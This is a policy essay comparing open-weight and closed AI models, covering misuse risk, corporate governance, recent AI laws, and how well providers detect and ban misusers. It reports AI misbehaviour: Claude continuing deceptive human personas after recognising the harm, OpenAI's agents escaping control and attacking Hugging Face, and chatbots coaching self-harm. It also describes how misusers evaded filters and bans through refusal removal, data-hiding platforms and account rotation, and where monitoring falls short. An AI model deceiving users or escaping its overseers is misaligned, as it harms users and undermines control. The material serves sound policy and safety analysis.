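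Later evidence has weakened the judgement about software flaws. It rested on the lack of any known case of criminals succeeding with open models, and on the assumption that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2's attempts cost an estimated $46 each. It stalled after about 11 steps, and the network had no active defenders, so this is some way short of a real break-in. But it is well beyond the 2024 paper's example of what models could do, in which ChatGPT and Llama 2 spotted a flaw in a short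 piece of pasted code.

Overall, AISI put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate in October was six to seven months. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* instead argues from the same trend that there is little point in debating who may use Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model for security work, if similar open models soon follow. I would not go that far on these numbers, since half a year is useful to defenders who spend it fixing vulnerabilities.

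When each release is measured only against what is already available, the total risk can creep up. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that even this version did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that such a comparison is "based on a moving target" and that no outsider oversaw it. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by a tenth, each increase would look modest, but together they would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

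Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen dangers. Someone still has to decide what to do when the evidence is thin. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay, would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be reduced. People who agree on all the numbers could still disagree about which default to adopt. But a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken restriction, cannot be reversed, which favours some caution about the most capable models. The AI Frontiers essay would accept mandatory outside evaluation before release,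 if necessary, which is close to what Amodei wants.

### Public information and the hard parts of a weapon

A common objection to restricting models is that the dangerous information is available elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues note that open models can give accurate facts about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. A summary of their paper from Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, calls one MIT study of this risk "a cautionary tale" because the study made no comparison with web search or closed models.

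The objection that the information is already public is a fair criticism of studies that only count correct answers. It is weaker when models do skilled work. The Firefox fixes in Epoch AI's test were public, but few people could have turned them into attacks. Experiments are needed to determine whether models give novices similar help in biology.

Another objection is that information was never the main obstacle to making biological or chemical weapons. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, an essay for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, Frank writes that a would-be maker also needs hands-on expertise, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and a way past the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. He adds that closed models can supply much of the same text, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever Congress does. He concludes that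 if biosecurity is the problem, Congress should strengthen it directly.

Better screening is a good idea whichever side is right, and Greenblatt, who feared open models far more than Frank does, expected it to remove most of the danger for now. But an attacker has to get past every obstacle, so making one easier raises the chance of success unless another is impassable. Frank's claim about closed models also depends on those models answering. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. This objection also gives little reassurance about hacking, which needs no laboratory.

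Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter, doubts that a provider's power to cut people off matters much. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he writes that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". Some of them were customers, including the state-backed hackers whose access OpenAI and Microsoft cut off. His argument is stronger as a prediction that such people will switch to one of the two million open models on Hugging Face.

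### Power in a few hands

Even a provider that stopped every criminal would be deciding what everyone else may do. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, for users who may have different needs and values. They also worry about dependence on a few models, and compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that mattered so much because most computers used the same makers' processors. The AI Frontiers essay calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent their tools from a handful of companies. It cites over 140,000 adapted versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen as evidence of what people do when they don't need a provider's permission.

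The best reply is that open weights spread this power less than their supporters hope. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing time to train the Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million at 2024 prices, and they doubted that open models would reduce the market power of the few companies that make the chips. The public therefore still depends on rich developers to give models away, and those developers can stop. By August 2025 Meta, long the leading American supporter of open models, had delayed its largest one and suggested it might keep future ones closed. Krikorian thinks power is moving to the software around the model, which controls what an AI agent can remember and do. A company can lock customers into that software even if the model inside is free.

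Concentration may still be harmful, but these points suggest that releasing weights is only one remedy, alongside competition law and public rules about what providers may refuse.

### Who profits from caution

Many supporters of open access suspect that AI companies talk about safety to protect their business. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that a company's business model helps predict its position on open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public, and cheap open models could reduce its profit margins. Krikorian reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. He finds it notable that the loudest safety warnings came "right around the time models got cheap enough" for competition to shift elsewhere. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's worries about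 hacking credible, but also notes that restrictions may favour large AI companies.

The timing is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it seems, because Krikorian himself dates Amodei's warning to Congress about open-source AI to 2023, well before Chinese open models threatened any company's revenue.

The same suspicion applies to the letter. NVIDIA sells chips, so it gains from every additional model that people want to run. Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, also signed, but signing did not commit them to publishing anything. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, calling a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape". Moonshot had commercial reasons for openness as well. Three days after unveiling K3, it ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers,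 and publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines.

Nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake, so questioning motives can't settle it. Those stakes are a reason to want evidence from organizations that sell neither models nor chips, such as AISI.

### Scrutiny, privacy and independence

Outside researchers who have a model's weights can study its inner workings, test it without a company's permission and repeat an experiment years later. Providers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which makes earlier results impossible to reproduce. AISI says that some of its safety research needs access to weights. The letter's signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which can become more secure when many people look at the code.

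The comparison with open-source software doesn't hold for misuse. When somebody finds a flaw in open-source software, users install the fix because the flaw endangers them. A fraudster has no reason to replace a helpful model with one that refuses him. A model can also be open to inspection without anyone having inspected it thoroughly. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed how 37 families of open models released since the start of 2025 had been evaluated. Only one met all four of the standards they propose, and most met none. Weights also reveal little about the training data. For outside scrutiny, a closed developer might offer much of the same benefit by giving independent researchers deep access.

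Open models can also protect privacy. A hospital that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone, while a customer of a hosted model has to trust the provider's promises. Hugging Face valued this privacy during its investigation because the attack logs contained stolen credentials. But a fraudster gets the same privacy as the hospital, and many users of open models don't get it because they rent the models from a hosting company that can see their requests.

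Governments and companies outside the United States have a further reason to want open weights, as no foreign provider can change or switch off a copy they already hold. But many of the strongest open models currently come from China, so users who want to avoid depending on American companies may end up depending on Beijing for the next version. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability" in July 2026. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If it chose control, existing downloads would keep working but fall further behind with every new closed model.

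## The case for public rules over company discretion

An AI model's developer usually decides alone how to release it, whether people use it through an interface or download it from Hugging Face. OpenAI chose what ChatGPT would refuse, and Moonshot chose to let anyone copy Kimi K3. Supporters of public rules find neither arrangement good enough. They think a company that writes its own rules, applies them and reports on the results is accountable only in name, because real accountability requires duties that someone else can enforce.

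The guest essay in Transformer on open models, written by members of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues for public rules over company discretion. It criticizes the lack of shared standards among developers for deciding whether to publish weights. It calls for conditions that become stricter as models become more capable, and suggests that in future some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

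OpenAI's policies illustrate the problem. Its Preparedness Framework is its general policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring the year before, calls the second policy "watered-down". The first commits OpenAI to working with outsiders on testing, while under the second OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The first also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the second applies mostly to models it releases. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the second policy, so the weaker commitments are the ones with legal force.

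OpenAI has also let the older policy go out of date. It had promised to review the policy at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had gone 17 months without updating it. By then it had judged that its forthcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities, a level for which the policy set out no safeguards. OpenAI slowed its training and promised an update, but it was writing the rules for Astra after it had built the model.

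### Responsibility follows control

Public rules can apply to others as well as developers. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) proposes that each rule should bind whoever controls the decision it covers. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source program for building websites, and describes himself as a firm supporter of open weights.

With a hosted model, one company usually controls training, access and updates. With open weights, several parties each hold part of that control, and Buytaert would divide the duties the same way. The developer would be responsible for testing the model and deciding to release it. A model host such as Hugging Face would be responsible for showing where a file came from and whether anyone had tampered with it. Whoever builds a product on the model would be responsible for what data and tools the product can access and whether a person must approve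 its actions. The user would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

Drupal already works roughly like this. If someone builds a fraudulent website with it, Buytaert blames the site's owner, not the Drupal project. But the project controls what happens when somebody reports a security flaw, so it has to prepare a fix before it makes the flaw public.

Buytaert once wanted an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for software. He now thinks general-purpose models have too many uses for a regulator to approve them as it approves drugs. He prefers the example of cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

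This scheme works well against careless businesses, such as one that lets an AI agent delete records without human approval. It does much less to stop a criminal who downloads a model and builds his own product. He sets the product's permissions, so the only duty left is his duty not to commit the crime. The law on bars has the same gap, since it doesn't cover people who drink at home.

Buytaert would let a government block the release of an open model only in exceptional cases, with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools. There must also be clear evidence that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, which it would not do if people could get a similar model from another country. He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, so fraud does not count. In July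 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that point, though he thought one eventually would.

A single government would struggle to meet the test's condition of reducing the danger while Chinese developers keep publishing strong models. If those developers are six months behind, blocking the leading model delays the danger by only about six months. The test also requires evidence before release, when the developer may be the only party that has examined the model. Buytaert would make developers responsible for testing, but Amodei's proposed outside tests would give a government better grounds for a decision.

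### Firms that run other people's models

In April 2024, the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub held a workshop on who should do what in the supply chain for open-weight models. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* observes that policymakers tend to focus on developers and overlook the firms that adapt, host or build on models.

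The workshop's example is sexual images of real people made without their consent. A developer can screen its training data, and someone who adapts the model can add filters. Model hosts can act against models designed to make these images, app builders can detect the images and let people report them, and social media platforms can limit their spread. The organisation acknowledges that with so many parties involved, each may leave the problem to the others.

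If responsibility follows control, a company that runs Kimi K3 for paying customers should have much the same duties over misuse as OpenAI has with ChatGPT. Those duties would cover a lot of use, because K3 needs such expensive chips that most people who want to use it, including most criminals, have to rent access. They would be most useful for the largest models, which are also likely to be the most dangerous, but would do almost nothing about small models that write phishing emails on a single graphics card.

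Some companies rent out only the chips and leave customers to install a model themselves. These companies can't easily read the requests sent to the model, so a duty to monitor use would make little sense for them. A duty to verify who is renting a large number of chips would be more realistic.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) contrasts this legal form with Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally binding. But the duties of a public benefit corporation are narrower than the name suggests, so they may not give the public the kind of claim that this view demands.

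The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which governs both companies, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using Claude might well count as materially affected. But under the same law, directors owe no duty to any person because of such an interest. The victim could try an ordinary negligence claim against Anthropic, but cannot sue its directors for failing to balance these interests.

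Only stockholders can bring such a suit, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million when that is less. Anthropic's planned stock market debut (The Irish Times, *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026) would therefore make a suit much easier to bring. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 2% stake would cost $20 billion. Stockholders can combine their holdings, so once the company was listed, 200 people with $10,000 of shares each would be enough.

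Stockholders who sued would still find it hard to win, because directors satisfy their duty to balance competing interests if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A suit could also push the company away from the public interest, since stockholders may complain that directors have given too little weight to profit.

Delaware's first ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation directors, in July 2026, was mainly about money. A privately held public benefit corporation had agreed to a financing deal that could raise two investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85% (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). Other stockholders complained that the directors had not properly checked for better terms elsewhere. In *Drakes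 Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), the judge dismissed their claims because they had not overcome the statute's protection for directors. He also concluded that directors selling control of a public benefit corporation do not have to aim only for the highest price.

That helps a board that wants to put safety before money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor whom Ortutay quotes, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could not easily refuse Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought he would run the site badly. The form gives directors more freedom to refuse such an offer, but does little to make a reluctant board refuse it.

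The reporting duty is weak too. A public benefit corporation must tell its stockholders at least every two years how well it has promoted its public benefit, but the board picks the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have added

Anthropic has added a trust to the basic corporate form. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the trustees would at first choose one of five directors and eventually three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), citing the company's October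 2026 share filing, reports that the trust elects most of the board, while the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

The trustees could therefore replace directors who ignored serious misuse. But the trustees decide whether to use this power, and people harmed by misuse have no say. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor quoted by Ortutay, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. That may be fairly soon, as The Irish Times expects Anthropic to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market.

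OpenAI's arrangement gives more power to public officials. It began as a nonprofit and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object when it restructured in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also publish an annual progress report.

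A San Francisco court can settle disputes over the agreement. State law also makes Delaware's attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI did not meet the conditions.

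When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. There is now some evidence against his claim. Not For Private Gain reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had held up other models.

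But the committee consists of part-time board members, and the campaign found no public sign that it had staff of its own. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, although OpenAI had committed to a second within a year. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how much of its work against misuse the promise covers.

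Public benefit status therefore gives the public no enforceable claim over misuse. Two state officials have a partial claim against OpenAI, but it comes from the company's nonprofit origins and the agreement they reached with it in 2025. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so nobody has an equivalent claim against it.

### What the laws now require

Four recent laws create duties that public authorities can enforce against AI developers. They mostly address disasters. California's SB 53, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon could qualify, but an ordinary phishing campaign would not.

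Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces such risks, and must follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and not punish whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks and incident reports (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply and covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, The Next Web reported that month.

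| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Fines since August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
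| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Open-weight developers | Same duties | Same duties | Spared some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Like the other two state laws, it applies to large frontier developers whether or not they publish their weights. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. This may be the most useful provision in any of the state laws for people who object to companies assessing themselves.

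The Californian fine is small for companies of this size. A developer that just reaches the revenue threshold would lose 0.2% of a year's revenue for one violation, and a larger one would lose a smaller share. The European maximum grows with the company, so one with $50 billion in turnover could owe $1.5 billion.

Outsiders also depend on officials to enforce the law. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the watchdog could publicise its complaint but not ask a court to decide it.

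The same duties affect open and hosted models differently. Both kinds of developer must report incidents, but a developer that has published its weights may never hear of one. The laws also barely cover anyone further down the supply chain. SB 53 applies to organisations that train frontier models, so a firm that only runs Kimi K3 for customers has no duties under it. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if they use more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so a person who publishes an abliterated model would normally not count as its developer.

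None of the duties described here requires a provider to catch an ordinary fraudster, so whether to ban one is still mostly up to OpenAI.

### Suing a company that has a name

Older, more general laws can reach further. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation, and relies on state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

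The suit shows what officials can do once they know whom to pursue. Bonta's office had already sent subpoenas, and OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Bonta complains that the company otherwise supplied little except public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. Because the suit concerns OpenAI's own agents during testing, it can't show how well the company stops customers from misusing its models.

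In August the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) also announced a subpoena over the same attack, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states seeking answers from the company. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users. Boone reports that these suits accuse the chatbot of coaching people to kill themselves or to hurt or kill others, which brings them closer to misuse. The Florida Attorney General is also trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

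CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC needed no new AI law for this, because it can already investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

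An official trying to do the same to whoever posted the abliterated copy of K3 would first have to identify that person, and might then find no assets to seize and no service for a court to change. This difference is the strongest evidence in these cases for preferring a known provider. However, no court has yet ruled against OpenAI in California's suit, and investigations can end without a penalty.

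Much of Bonta's case is that OpenAI promised strict controls and did not keep to them. A company that had promised less would be harder to accuse of deception, so lawyers may advise companies to make fewer and vaguer commitments. OpenAI's two frameworks suggest that this risk is real. A duty set by law avoids the problem, because a company can't weaken it by rewriting its own policy.

### Large firms and national borders

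Critics reply that rules like these will protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Buytaert supports regulation but warns that requirements only the largest developers can meet could shield them from competition without making anyone safer. A company with hundreds of lawyers can handle an annual audit more easily than a new rival can.

The state laws partly address this objection by reserving their fullest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, especially for a developer that gives its models away. A small company could publish a very capable model and have fewer legal duties than a large one that keeps a weaker model behind an interface. Lawmakers could base the threshold on capability tests instead, but then some small developers would have to pay for the tests, which is the burden the critics object to.

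Public rules are harder to enforce across borders. A developer in Beijing that sells in California or the EU may fall under their laws, and regulators can threaten its sales there, but the threat is weak if it does little business in those places. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model, but that does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. National rules may even make matters worse if they lead users to switch from a supervised domestic provider to a foreign model that they run themselves.

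Legal duties on the firms that run models would reduce this problem somewhat. An American company that offers Kimi K3 to American customers is subject to American courts even if Moonshot is not. A law could require the company to keep records, respond to reports of misuse and ban offenders, regardless of who trained the model. But some customers would move to hosts abroad, and those with enough hardware would run the model themselves.

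## Whether provider controls catch and stop misuse

A legal duty to ban offenders helps only if the provider can find them. Outsiders know little about how often providers do, because the providers hold the records. Most direct evidence comes from what companies choose to publish about the people they caught. Outside groups have mainly tested how models respond to harmful requests, which is a narrower question.

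### What Anthropic reported in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. The users included suspected state hackers, criminals, spyware sellers and political activists. Anthropic says it used each case to improve its safeguards and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

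Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they are a good guide to what determined people can do with Claude but a poor guide to how often people try. Nearly all the facts come from Anthropic, and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* relies on the company's account throughout. Some outside support comes from Microsoft, which had published its own findings in July on a method that one group of Russian hackers in the report used against hotel guests.

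With one exception, the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos. The exception was an attempt at distillation by Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, which gave up on Fable when the safeguards hindered it. This is encouraging, but there are other possible reasons why Anthropic found so little misuse of these two models. It launched Fable 5 during 2026, so people had less time to misuse it, and the general public can't use Mythos. Anthropic may also have missed some cases.

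### How much harm came before the ban

In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including details of party donors and members, student applications (some from minors) and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The activist also built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement, and closing an account does not remove the details already there.

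A China-based app studio reached far more people through over 20 dating apps. The apps promised real human matches, but about three in four profiles were personas run by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person, and users had to buy credits to keep talking. The total harm was presumably greater, since these figures cover only two weeks.

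Claude's refusals did almost nothing to stop the dating apps. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the customer was paying to talk to someone presented as human, so a provider can recognise this kind of misuse only by looking across many accounts. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway, including with users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

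Anthropic says it stopped another operation early, before the network found an audience. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, had built about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching account on X, plus more than 250 accounts to comment on the stories. The network had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It had probably been running for months, since the agency registered the sites in mid-2025 and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards. Most of the articles drew little response from real readers. That may reflect the quality of the propaganda as much as the ban, since Anthropic observes that such campaigns often fail to reach a genuine audience.

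Providers have a better chance of stopping propaganda than hacking because propaganda does its harm later. A propagandist plans the campaign and writes the material on Claude before anyone reads it, which gives Anthropic time to act. Anthropic admits that after publication it can no longer see the operation itself and has to rely on public sources. A hacker can do the damage while still using the model. In one case in the report, criminals stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first entering its systems, so even banning them within a day would have been too late.

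### What the biology filters blocked

An automatic filter can act before a model has given any help. In five biology cases that Anthropic describes, its filters did this only some of the time. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

In May 2026, a filter blocked requests for help with a grant application to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The work was planned for a military research institute. Staff investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform hid their requests by using a service that retained no data. This left little history to review, so later monitoring might not have caught the requests that the filter blocked. The bans that followed were less effective, as the operator regained access within days.

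Another researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The conversations ran to thousands of messages, all with Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones block this kind of work. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical. That is plausible for weak models, although the company was assessing its own product.

The filters let other work through. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It proposed removing a gene to weaken a virus from the family that includes smallpox. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's effect. In the last two cases, researchers redesigned venoms and toxins with little interference. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the filter to keep novices away from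 known weapons capable of catastrophe, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. It did ban these researchers, but because they were in unsupported countries.

Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably detect an expert's intent when the work could be used for either medicine or weapons. It wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to approved users and to keep enough data to identify misuse. The provider would then resemble Kraakman's chaperone, who knows the client, more than a bouncer who judges one request at a time.

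### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses a larger sample, which gives a better idea of what hackers more commonly do with a hosted model. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, after automatic systems and staff investigations identified the users. It excludes other accounts banned for hacking in that period because they lacked enough detail to classify using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The paper records 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

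Most users wanted help preparing an attack. About two-thirds (560 accounts) used Claude to develop malware, and nearly as many used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three parts: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Multiplying them instead would give a score of zero to someone who built working malware but had no known victim. The acknowledged disadvantage of adding them is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

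The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The way accounts were chosen might also have contributed. Someone who runs a live attack through Claude leaves more evidence to classify than someone who asks for one script, so investigating live attacks more closely would bring more high-risk accounts into the sample.

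There is some evidence that these users changed what they were doing. Requests related to finding accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and those related to automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. But better detection of live attacks could produce the same pattern. The paper's claim that more people are using AI for hacking may well be true, but a changing mix of requests within a selected group of banned accounts can't show it.

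### Why counts of bans cannot give a detection rate

All 832 accounts belong to people who got caught. To know how good Anthropic is at catching hackers, one would also have to know how many it missed:

Detection rate = misusers caught ÷ (misusers caught + misusers missed)

Anthropic knows roughly how many misusers it has caught, but nobody knows how many it has missed. The same number of bans could therefore come from excellent monitoring of a small problem or poor monitoring of a huge one.

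| Accounts misusing a model | Share caught | Accounts banned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| 8,000 | 10% | 800 |
| 80,000 | 1% | 800 |

A rise in bans is just as hard to interpret. If the company banned 1,600 accounts the next year, misuse might have doubled, or the company might have become twice as good at finding it. Some of the bans may also be mistakes.

An account does not always correspond to one person. According to Anthropic, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, so banning all 29 would stop only one misuser. The grant application involving the smallpox family of viruses came through a single account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

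Providers' own monitoring misses some misuse. Anthropic removed a Russian operator who was using Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic, but its monitoring had not flagged the operation, which it first identified after a tip from investigators at the project All Eyes on Wagner.

Two methods could give better estimates of how much misuse a provider detects. In the first, an outside tester, with the provider's agreement, would open 100 accounts, use them for harmless imitations of real misuse and count how many the provider found without help. This would measure the detection rate directly, but only for the kinds of misuse tested. In the second, the provider would check outside tips against its own records. If outsiders reported 20 misusers and the provider had already found five of them, its detection rate might be around 25%. Biologists estimate the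 number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method will overestimate the detection rate if outsiders tend to notice the same careless people that the provider does.

Anthropic has done one search that started from a group of users instead of from banned accounts. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. However, the search could cover only users whose institutions Anthropic had identified.

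### How models answer would-be terrorists

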